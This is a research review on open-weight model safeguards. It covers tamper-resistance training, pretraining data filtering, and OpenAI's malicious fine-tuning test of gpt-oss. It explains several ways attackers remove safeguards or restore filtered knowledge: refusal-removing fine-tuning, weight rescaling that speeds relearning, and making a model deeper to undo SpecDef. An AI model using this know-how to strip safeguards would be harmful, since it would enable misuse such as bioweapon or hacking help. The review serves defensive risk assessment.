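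Qi and colleagues test whether a model has really lost some knowledge by fine-tuning it on data that doesn't contain that knowledge. If the ability returns, the knowledge must still have been in the model. Both defences they studied, RepNoise and TAR, failed this test. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on a hundred harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and training the TAR model on harmless text largely restored its biosecurity score.

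Later training is probably easy to undo mainly because it leaves the model's underlying abilities largely unchanged. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work that compared fine-tuning to putting a wrapper around those abilities. If that is right, TAR, RepNoise and similar methods make the wrapper harder to remove, but an attacker still only has to find one way through it, which is much less work than teaching the model the knowledge from scratch.

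Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to improve these methods. Most defences that train against tampering use only a narrow class of attacks, so training against a wider mix might also protect against new attacks. Developers could also run the training for much longer, or begin it during pretraining. They also suggest studying models that never learned a dangerous subject and training other models to resemble them internally. However, they accept that training a finished model may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

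*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) explores larger simulated attacks, and *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences erode as the attacker keeps training. Larger simulated attacks are worth trying because TAR's ran for only 64 steps, and an attacker can easily run many more. But training the defence would then take more compute, and larger simulated attacks don't remove the knowledge the attacker is trying to recover.

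Starting the defence during pretraining or leaving dangerous material out of the training data therefore looks more promising than another variation on TAR. These approaches are harder to apply to refusals, because a model that can write a persuasive email can also write a fraudulent one, and no developer can remove that ability without making the model much less useful. Later training may be the only option for refusals, but so far it provides little protection against someone who has the weights and is determined to remove the safeguards.

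## Does leaving dangerous material out of the training data work better?

In most tests so far, data filtering has resisted fine-tuning better than safeguards added in later training, at least when the aim is to keep a body of technical knowledge out of a model. Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that an attacker supplies. An October 2026 paper disputes how much of the measured resistance comes from the missing knowledge.

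### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether leaving a dangerous subject out of the training data makes a model harder to misuse. They tried to exclude biology relevant to weapons without making the models worse at anything else.

The filter has two stages. The first looks for 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had picked out of scientific papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it classifies as too close to the dangerous subject. Filtering all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

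The classifier is there because the keyword stage flags too much harmless text. In one check, the keyword stage caught 98% of the relevant papers, but roughly half of what it flagged was harmless. The team also trained one model without the classifier, removing everything the keyword stage flagged, and another that used the classifier only in the last part of training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text. O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test, whose questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, and three other models could all answer about a third of the questions without seeing the question, so the team dropped that third. In a second version, the model rates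 each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. Random guessing scores about 25% on either version.

| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keywords, with the classifier added late in training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

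Filtering lowered the models' scores to about chance when they couldn't compare the answer options, and lowered their general knowledge scores by less than two points. Scores fell less on ordinary multiple choice, partly because the unfiltered model scored low to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size with far more training, scored about 65% on the same questions. A stronger model might also infer more from the related biology that a filter leaves in, and this experiment can't show how much.

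### Resistance to fine-tuning

The longest attack in the study fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the subject that filtering had removed. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that they were more than ten times as resistant as models protected by the best later training. They mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a later training method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

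Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a cleaner test of whether the knowledge is absent. RepNoise and TAR had failed this test when Qi and colleagues tried it, and circuit breaking quickly failed it here. The filtered models' scores didn't change. Anyone who wants a filtered model to have the knowledge therefore has to supply it, which is an advantage over methods that only hide it.

Filtering worked less well against one attack that disturbed the model's activations. The attack raised scores on multiple-choice questions but not when the model rated each answer separately, so the team suspects that it taught the model tricks for multiple-choice tests. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to this attack.

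The team also tried teaching the models falsehoods. They had another model rewrite the scientific papers with wrong information, then mixed the rewritten papers into the last part of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores. O'Brien and colleagues think the false papers may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

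Ten thousand steps is a long attack by the standards of this research, but not a large obstacle for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model can use information it didn't learn in training if the user pastes it into the prompt or lets the model search for it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the abstract of a particular research paper but not without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts.

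Circuit breaking helped with this because it interferes with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer even when given the abstract. But fine-tuning removed that protection, and no defence or combination of defences in the study held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract along with the questions.

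O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model may add little. This is fairly convincing when the answer is in one abstract, but less so when the task requires knowing what to look for and combining information from many papers, which is where a novice would most want help.

Filtering might still be useful there. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a model that never learned virology would be poor at helping with virology research, even with access to the whole literature. They knew of no direct test of this in large models. Such a test seems to be one of the most useful experiments to run on filtering, because real attackers will have search tools. In OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test of gpt-oss, web browsing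 and removing refusals were the two main sources of improvement in biology.

Closed developers can benefit from the same weakness. A company could filter a subject out of its model's training data and then give only trusted users access to a database on that subject.

### Halving the biology data in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company cut several of the model's biology datasets by about half. The team compared gpt-oss with the closed o4-mini, which had about the same general ability but no such cut to its biology data. After the team trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict.

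This result provides little evidence about thorough filtering. Cutting the number of documents about a technique from 1,000 to 500 may still leave plenty for a model to learn it. Halving a dataset should matter most for facts that appear only once or twice. The two models also differed in other ways that could have hidden a small effect. OpenAI separately filtered gpt-oss's data for hazardous material, and the comparison wasn't designed to measure that filter's effect.

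Wallace and colleagues suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on the missing biology. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that putting the filtered documents back might make the model more dangerous. Training on those documents would have been the most direct test of whether the filtering had any effect. Casper and colleagues add that developers seldom publish how much data they filtered or how much computation they used to do it, so outsiders can't easily tell why one filter worked and another didn't.

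### What filtering can and can't leave out

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents. A model can't easily guess the details of a laboratory method, so removing the papers that describe it leaves a gap in the model's knowledge. Filtering works less well on attitudes, because a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to go along with a harmful request, and it can learn to do either from almost any text.

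O'Brien and colleagues tested this distinction on two small models that Pratyush Maini and colleagues had built, one of them trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it was much easier to get harmful answers from it with a prompt full of examples of such answers. Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model needs some understanding of bad behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true of attitudes but not of technical knowledge.

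A model trained without material on a subject can still learn to refuse requests about it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data as a harmless stand-in for something dangerous. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one did. A developer can therefore use filtering to limit what a model knows and refusal training to shape how the same model responds.

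Filtering is harder for hacking, because people who defend networks or fix software flaws need to know how attacks work. A filter thorough enough to prevent attacks might have to remove most writing on computer security, and perhaps some ordinary programming. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. This difficulty limits what filtering can do about cyberattacks, the most immediate worry about open language models. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering out narrow scientific topics has worked less well than filtering out whole fields.

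Filtering smaller pieces of text does less harm to what a model learns about neighbouring subjects. A history of a hospital may contain two paragraphs of medicine, and a filter that judges whole documents must either keep those paragraphs or discard the entire history. Rathi and Radford hid individual medical tokens and left the rest of the document in place. For the same loss of medical ability, the model lost less of its ability in biology than it did with document filtering.

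They measured the effect of filtering by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. To match their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computation if they had filtered documents and over 7,000 times less if they had filtered tokens. Both figures grew with model size, which is encouraging for developers of large open models, though the leading ones are hundreds of times larger than any model in this study.

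### How quickly other filtered models relearn

Resistance to 305 million tokens looks much less impressive beside *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), a later study of the same general approach. Glarou and Jaggi also filtered medical text out of the training data, then fine-tuned their models on medical papers until the models predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. This took only 0.10 million tokens for a model of about 1 billion parameters.

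The two studies gave the attacker different goals. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer hard questions about medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the most efficient training settings for each model they attacked. The studies differed in subject matter and model size too, so their results don't contradict each other. But the number of tokens a model can withstand means little unless we also know what the attacker was trying to achieve.

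Glarou and Jaggi then tried to improve on filtering by using some of the removed documents as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting medical text. In simplified form, that step is

θ ← θ + c · η · ∇L_F(θ)

where L_F is the loss on the removed documents, η is the ordinary step size and c sets the strength of the suppression. Adding the gradient, instead of subtracting it, pushes the model away from the subject.

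The attacker now needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, the increase was only threefold. The suppression barely affected how well the models predicted general text, but it did make them worse at biology. Unlearning raised the number of tokens needed by less than 50% at every model size. This supports the view that a defence works better if it starts during pretraining, though 2.09 million tokens is still only 0.01% of what the largest model read in training.

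Filtering is also common in specialised biology models, which developers usually release openly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models that learn patterns in proteins much as a language model learns patterns in text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses and hardly changed their predictions about other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the ability for less than $80 of computing time, even in the largest model.

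The price rose with model size, so Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a serious obstacle for much larger models. Glarou and Jaggi's results give less reason to expect this from filtering alone, because their attacker needed roughly the same number of tokens for larger models as for smaller ones. Only the versions with suppression became steadily harder to retrain as they grew.

### The rescaling challenge

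*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct challenge to Deep Ignorance. It argues that how fast a model relearns something depends partly on how its weights are scaled, which is unrelated to the information they contain.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it outputs a × b, the attacker wants it to output 2, and the loss is half the squared error:

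L = ½(ab − 2)²

One step of size 0.1 changes the weights to

a′ = a + 0.1 · (2 − ab) · b

b′ = b + 0.1 · (2 − ab) · a

With a = 1 and b = 1, the output is 1. One step moves both weights to 1.1, and the output becomes 1.21. With a = 3 and b = 1/3, the output is also 1, so nobody could tell the two models apart by using them. But the same step moves a to about 3.03 and b to about 0.63, which gives an output of about 1.92. The second model nearly reaches the target in one step, while the first covers about a fifth of the distance.

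The difference comes from the sizes of the weights. When the output is 1, a single step raises it by 0.1 × (a² + b²) + 0.01. The sum a² + b² is 2 in the first model and about 9.1 in the second.

Large language models also contain pairs of weight tables that affect the output only through their product. Before fine-tuning, an attacker can multiply one table by a number and divide the other by the same number. This takes almost no computation and leaves every answer unchanged, but it can make the model learn faster. Rosati and colleagues removed an ability from a small model and found that rescaling cut the number of steps needed to restore it from 280 to 25, although they tried this only once.

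They also prove more generally that the absence of information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will be slow to learn it. Suppose a model outputs a × x, where x is either 1 or −1, and an attacker wants it to output x. If the developer releases it with a = 0, it always outputs 0, which contains no information about the right answer. Yet one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always correct.

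The proof is sound, but it only addresses what can be guaranteed. The toy model is one step from success because its input already contains the answer. A language model that has never read about a laboratory method may be much further from success, and only experiments can show how far.

### Testing Deep Ignorance again

Rosati and colleagues ran such an experiment on two of the original Deep Ignorance models, the unfiltered one and the one with keyword filtering throughout. They fine-tuned both for 293 updates on questions from the biology test and held out 100 questions to check what the models had learned. They repeated each attack three times, with the training questions in a different order each time.

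| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

Rescaling the filtered model removed the whole gap on the training questions and more than half of it on the held-out ones. Slowing the unfiltered model, which had been trained on all the dangerous material, made it look slightly more resistant than the filtered model as released. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance after accounting for scaling.

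That goes beyond their results. The held-out questions measure knowledge better, because a model can improve on the training questions by memorising them. On the held-out questions, the filtered model still scored lower, 54% against 60%. With only 100 questions, the difference is six answers and could easily be chance. But rescaling had improved the filtered model by only about nine answers, so the main effect is uncertain too.

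A bigger problem is that the experiments never tested whether rescaling could make the unfiltered model learn faster. They compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered one that was either left alone or slowed down. An attacker would choose the fastest scaling for whichever model they had. If rescaling also speeds up the unfiltered model, much of the original gap could return. The slowed model shows that a developer could fake resistance by choosing an awkward scaling, but an attacker could reverse the scaling.

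The attack was also far shorter than the original one, and it trained the models on test questions instead of scientific papers. The questions came from the full test, including the third of them that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because models could answer them without knowing any biology. Some of what the models learned in 293 updates may therefore have been how to spot the right answer without knowing the biology. All the runs used plain gradient descent with one step size, and Rosati and colleagues say that other training methods need their own analysis.

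The paper is still a good reason to distrust any claim of tamper resistance that rests only on the number of steps a model withstood. Developers should rescale a model in several ways before attacking it, as a real attacker could, and report the fastest recovery. A fair repeat of this experiment would do that for both models, test them on several hundred held-out questions that can't be answered by guessing, and continue for thousands of steps. It would be inexpensive, since Rosati and colleagues needed only one graphics processor.

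Rescaling can make a model learn faster from the text an attacker has, but it can't supply text the attacker lacks. Filtering should therefore protect best when the missing material is hard to find or takes an expert to assemble. Filtering protected the protein models poorly because most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues suggest restricting access to the most dangerous data as well as leaving it out of training.

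## How expensive can removing a safeguard be made?

Anyone who has a model's weights can always keep training them, and in the extreme case could overwrite every weight and train a new model. A developer can therefore only make removing a safeguard expensive, not impossible. Whether that is worth doing depends on how expensive the developer can make removal, and for how long.

### Slowing an attacker down

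A developer could try to make a safeguard harder to remove by making the model slow to train further. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works out the limits of this approach. Rosati also led the later paper that challenged Deep Ignorance by rescaling its models.

Their analysis rests on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. Suppose a model has two weights, u and v, and the attacker wants to bring both to zero:

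L(u, v) = ½(Hu² + v²)

A training step of size η changes them to

u′ = (1 − ηH)u

v′ = (1 − η)v

H is the largest curvature. If the step size η is greater than 2/H, u overshoots zero and grows with every step. When H is 1, a single step of size 1 brings both weights to zero. When H is 1,000,000, the step size has to stay below 0.000002, and halving v takes about 350,000 steps. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so changes this small can disappear in rounding.

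More sophisticated training methods do better, but curvature still slows them. For a simple bowl-shaped loss, the best general method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to get within ε of the lowest loss after about

√(2HD²/ε) steps

where D is the distance from the starting weights to the best ones. A hundredfold increase in H multiplies this number by ten.

A defender could also try to increase D, but Rosati and colleagues think this is unpromising because a pretrained model's weights are already close to weights that do most tasks well. They also reject trapping the attacker where no small change improves the model. Such traps are rare in large networks, and the ordinary randomness of training can free an attacker from one, so curvature is the remaining option.

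SpecDef greatly enlarges some of the numbers in a layer and adds another layer that cancels the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. The later paper found that modest rescaling can make a model learn faster, but extreme rescaling makes each training step overshoot.

SpecDef changed Llama 3.1 8B's scores on general tests by no more than a point. When SpecDef was applied at a high enough strength, every attempt to retrain the model on blocked biology made it much worse at predicting ordinary text. Rosati and colleagues count that as a success, since a broken model is of little use to an attacker. They got similar results with gpt-oss-20b. They also tested an image model whose developers had removed its ability to produce nudity. After an attacker retrained it, a detector found 311 instances of nudity in its output with no defence, 128 with an earlier defence and none with SpecDef.

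However, SpecDef blocks legitimate fine-tuning as thoroughly as harmful fine-tuning. A hospital could run the protected model but couldn't adapt it to its own records, which removes one of the main reasons to want open weights. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions could slow training only on harmful material.

### What an informed attacker can undo

The paper's main result is that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can reverse it. Let M be the largest factor by which any layer of the model stretches its input. The theorem states that an attacker can reduce M to its k-th root, without changing the model's answers, by making the model about k times as deep. To bring M down to some tolerable level m, the attacker needs

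k = log M / log m

If m is 10 and the developer sets M to a million, k is 6. Increasing M to a trillion takes the developer almost no effort, but it only doubles k to 12. The attacker's cost is proportional to the size of the enlarged model, so the developer can't raise that cost very far this way.

Rosati and colleagues tested this on a model with 360 million parameters, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. The attacker had to make the model roughly four to ten times larger, depending on the defence's strength. Against the strongest version, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. These increases are trivial for a small model, but for one that already needs a rack of processors, they could exclude hobbyists, though not a government or a large company.

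The proof assumes that the model's inputs are bounded and that the operations between its weight matrices don't amplify signals much. Standard language models roughly meet these conditions. The proof also assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. It leaves out attackers who could train their own model from scratch or train another model to copy the protected one.

Rosati and colleagues apply the result to any method that works by slowing harmful training. This seems too broad if it includes data filtering, because the attack reduces H but doesn't supply knowledge the model never had. They also dismiss D on the grounds that pretrained weights are already close to good ones, which is least convincing when the developer left a whole subject out of pretraining.

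They compared a filtered model with earlier defences by retraining each one at several learning rates until it scored above 60% on a public biology test. The table gives the average number of steps this took at the learning rate that worked fastest.

| Model | Steps to pass 60% |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B without a defence | 10 |
| Llama with RMU, an unlearning method | 23 |
| Llama with circuit breaking | 23 |
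| Llama with RepNoise | 30 |
| Llama with TAR | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, filtered | 126 |

The Deep Ignorance model was a different, less capable model to begin with, so filtering may not explain its lead. The count also depends heavily on the attack, since filtered models from the same project had withstood 10,000 steps of training on scientific papers.

To protect against determined attackers, Rosati and colleagues suggest looking outside training. They mention, but don't develop, hardware attestation (a chip proves what software it is running), functional encryption (a user can compute only approved functions of encrypted data), and compiling a model into a form that is hard to alter. A model that ran only on approved chips, or that nobody could modify, would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

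### The removal cost in dollars

The longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models probably cost about $200 in computing time. It had not fully removed the safeguard by the end, so full removal by that route would have cost more. But the number of arithmetic operations involved suggests that an efficient attacker could have run the same attack for much less than $200.

Other filtered models have taken less computation to restore. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* examined Evo 2, an open model that learns patterns in DNA, whose developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Fine-tuning restored the missing ability in less than an hour on one processor.

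However good safeguards become, an attacker won't pay more to remove one than it would cost to train an equivalent model from scratch. The effective limit is probably lower, because an attacker doesn't need the model's unrelated abilities, such as translation.

Both the removal cost and the ceiling fall over time. If costs fall by a factor of g each year, a safeguard that must stay beyond a budget B for t years has to cost at least

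C = B · gᵗ

to remove today. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these give a 4.2-fold fall in cost.

Suppose the aim is to keep the removal cost above $10,000 for three years. If only hardware improves, removing the safeguard has to cost about $27,000 today ($10,000 × 1.4³). At the combined rate, it has to cost about $740,000 ($10,000 × 4.2³). These figures are about 140 and 3,700 times the $200 estimate.

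The combined rate probably overstates how quickly removing a safeguard will get cheaper. Much algorithmic progress comes from better model designs and better pretraining, which make new models cheaper to train but do little to help someone alter an existing one. Attackers will also find better fine-tuning methods, but there is no obvious reason to expect a threefold improvement every year.

The combined rate applies more naturally to the ceiling. A model that cost $10 million to train would cost about $135,000 to match after three years, and less than $10,000 after five. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, for example, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate that AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. That is a fall of about 1.8-fold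 a year, not counting improvements in algorithms.

### Does removal cost more for larger models?

The $200 estimate is for a model with about 7 billion parameters, and the leading open models are far larger. A simple way to describe the effect of size is

C = C₀ · (N/N₀)ᵏ

where C₀ is the removal cost for a model with N₀ parameters, N is the size of the larger model and k measures how fast the cost grows. (This k has nothing to do with the one in the theorem.) With C₀ = $200 and N₀ = 7 billion, a model with 700 billion parameters is 100 times larger. To reach $27,000, k has to be about 1.07. To reach $740,000, it has to be about 1.78.

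The cost of processing one token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so k is 1 if large and small models need the same number of tokens to relearn something. Restoring the 700-billion-parameter model would then cost $20,000, fairly close to the easier target. For k to exceed 1, larger models must need more tokens.

Glarou and Jaggi made some of the first relevant measurements. Combining the number of tokens needed to retrain their filtered models with the cost-per-token rule gives a rough value of k for each method.

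| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 million | 0.10 million | 0.88 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million | 0.94 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 million | 0.23 million | 1.16 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million | 1.76 |

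Suppression comes very close to the 1.78 that the harder target requires, but extrapolating from this would be a mistake. The implied k for suppression varies from about 1.3 to 2.4 between neighbouring model sizes. Glarou and Jaggi also used a weaker suppression setting for the largest model and pretrained only one model of each kind at each size. Their largest model is hundreds of times smaller than the leading open models.

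The starting cost matters as much as k. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on two million tokens costs well under a dollar, so the cost would have to keep growing steeply over a huge range of model sizes before it deterred anyone.

The target also rose with model size, because each filtered model had to match an unfiltered one of the same size, and larger unfiltered models have more medical knowledge. A real attacker needs a certain level of help, whatever the model's size. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples and may infer more from related subjects, so they could reach that level sooner. Many of the largest open models also use only some of their weights for each token, so retraining them takes less compute than their total size suggests.

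The 30-fold and 7,000-fold figures from Rathi and Radford measure how much ability filtering removed, so they don't establish the cost of restoring that ability. Hossain and colleagues note that studies of tamper resistance differ in their attacks, threat models and measures, which makes their removal costs hard to combine into one trend. A useful study would attack models of several sizes until they all reached the same level of ability, and report the cost in dollars.

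Making it expensive to remove a safeguard by fine-tuning helps only if the training-free attacks studied in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* are expensive too.

### Expertise and data

Fine-tuning a large model takes skill as well as computing time, and for some attackers lack of skill has probably been a bigger obstacle than a $200 computing bill. AI agents that write and run code are reducing the skill required.

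Righetti and colleagues tested how difficult it is to restore Evo 2's missing knowledge of human viruses. Black had partly restored it in an experiment that took several weeks. Lukosiute, who had no background in biology, used a coding agent to repeat the experiment in a weekend for about $760, and the agent never refused to help.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the agent's contribution, because Lukosiute had worked as an AI engineer and could use published training code that was not available to Black. The result was also modest, since the altered model became clearly better at predicting the viral sequences it had trained on, but its improvement on other human viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues add that other public models already do better than this one, so the experiment created little new risk. But it suggests that developers shouldn't count on a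 shortage of skilled people for long, since agents are improving quickly.

Data may be a more lasting obstacle. AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train, but it learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to build. If a dangerous ability depends on measurements that nobody has published, cheap computing won't supply them. However, the data missing from Evo 2's training set were already public. An agent can also collect information scattered across many papers, so some data that are hard to assemble now may become easier to assemble.

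Like Maiwald and colleagues, Righetti and colleagues want to restrict access to dangerous data, especially new data on viruses that could cause pandemics. This could raise the cost of removing a safeguard much more than another improvement in training methods would, because an attacker might be unable to buy the missing data at any price. The restrictions would have to be in place before the data became public.

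### Who would a $10,000 removal cost deter?

Making a safeguard cost $10,000 to remove would stop most merely curious people and probably many petty criminals. It would not stop a state. It might not stop a well-funded group trying to build a biological weapon either, because a group that can afford the necessary laboratory, materials and staff can probably afford another $10,000.

Sharing also spreads the cost. If someone spends $27,000 to remove a safeguard and 1,000 people download the altered model, the cost is $27 per user. Sharing may matter less for biological weapons than for ordinary refusals, since a group that paid to restore a model's ability to help with such weapons would have good reason to keep it secret. A high removal cost is therefore most useful for abilities that few people want and would be unlikely to share.

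### Buying time

A safeguard that someone will eventually remove can still be worth having if it delays misuse until other defences are ready. Raising the removal cost by a factor of r buys

log r / log g years

A tenfold increase in the cost of removing a safeguard would be cancelled out in almost seven years if costs fall 1.4-fold a year, but in only about 19 months if they fall 4.2-fold. This is a fairly strong argument for continuing the research, because a tenfold improvement is not implausible. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that filtering pretraining data had improved on the best safeguards added by later training by more than that.

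Any delay from a safeguard lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model without it, which could take a few months given the recent gap between the best Chinese and American open models. Three years of protection would require every developer near the frontier to adopt comparable safeguards, and none of the methods tested so far can ensure that.

The delay also helps little unless people use it to prepare other defenses. For biology, Righetti and colleagues recommend mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that suppliers can refuse to make dangerous sequences. Screening could stop an attacker who had already removed a model's safeguards, but suppliers would have to keep improving it as AI models became able to design sequences that current systems miss.

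## How can a developer estimate the worst case before release?

A developer that can't stop people from removing a safeguard needs to know what its model could do without it. The usual safety tests don't measure this, because they cover only the version the developer is about to publish. In a malicious fine-tuning test, the developer makes its own model as dangerous as it can, then measures what the model can do.

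### What tests of the released version miss

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, estimated possible harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI object that a determined attacker won't use the model as released.

One of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss shows how much a developer can underestimate the worst case by testing only the unaltered model. The test consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, on which human experts score roughly 20%. The released model scored about zero because it always refused. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further in biology, it scored higher than the experts. The original score was accurate for someone using the unaltered model, but it would have badly misled anyone deciding whether to publish the weights.

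CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 has a similar limitation. The model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks. It never refused any of ten tasks that involved building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed, and it calls its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. Its biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. The assessment therefore gives very little idea of how much an altered GLM-5.2 could help with a biological weapon.

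### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran its malicious fine-tuning test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could train the model much further but could not build an equivalent one from scratch. To simulate this attacker, the team used OpenAI's best internal methods for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

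The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general scientific ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

For biology, they trained the model on specialist tasks and taught it to use a web browser better. They compared the trained model with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking).

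| What the test covered | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

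The last test is probably the hardest to pass by memorising, because biologists based it on procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. Even before the extra training, gpt-oss scored higher than the rival open models. It still did worse than human experts at finding faults in procedures.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, supplied four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include.

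The gains in hacking were much smaller. Training gpt-oss on 264 security puzzles raised its score on harder, professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals gave the attacker no advantage. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly, misusing its tools and abandoning promising approaches.

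The team also estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's internal rules define a "High" level of capability, which in biology means that a model can give a novice enough help to create a known biological threat. The company had judged o3 to be below that level. Since the altered gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3 and only slightly ahead of other open models, Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

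The test was a far better basis for that decision than a refusal rate would have been, but it may not have found the worst case. The training set was fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and the team used only simple tools.

### An unequal comparison

OpenAI gave the open rivals neither the same malicious training nor the same tools. Let A(m, B) be the best score on dangerous tasks that a holder can get from model m by spending B on altering it. A fair comparison would use the same budget for both models:

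A(gpt-oss, B) − A(rival, B)

What OpenAI measured was closer to

A(gpt-oss, $1 million or more) − A(rival, $0)

although it did use jailbreaks to get past the rivals' refusals. A holder with more money can always choose not to spend it, so A never falls as B rises. The second difference is therefore at least as large as the first, and gpt-oss probably looked more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was.

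This error makes the estimate of gpt-oss's added risk more cautious. Wallace and colleagues likewise say that most differences in setup probably favoured their model. But the study also underestimated the rivals' own worst case, so open models as a group may already have been more dangerous in August 2025 than it suggests, though it can't show by how much.

The comparison with o3 has a different problem, which makes the release look safer. It used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, which the public could not use. OpenAI treated this version as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from o3 by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. An attacker whom OpenAI might detect and ban could have got much less from o3, and so might have gained from gpt-oss even though it scored lower. Scoring below o3 is therefore reasonable evidence that gpt-oss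 was below the High level, but weaker evidence that the release gave attackers nothing new.
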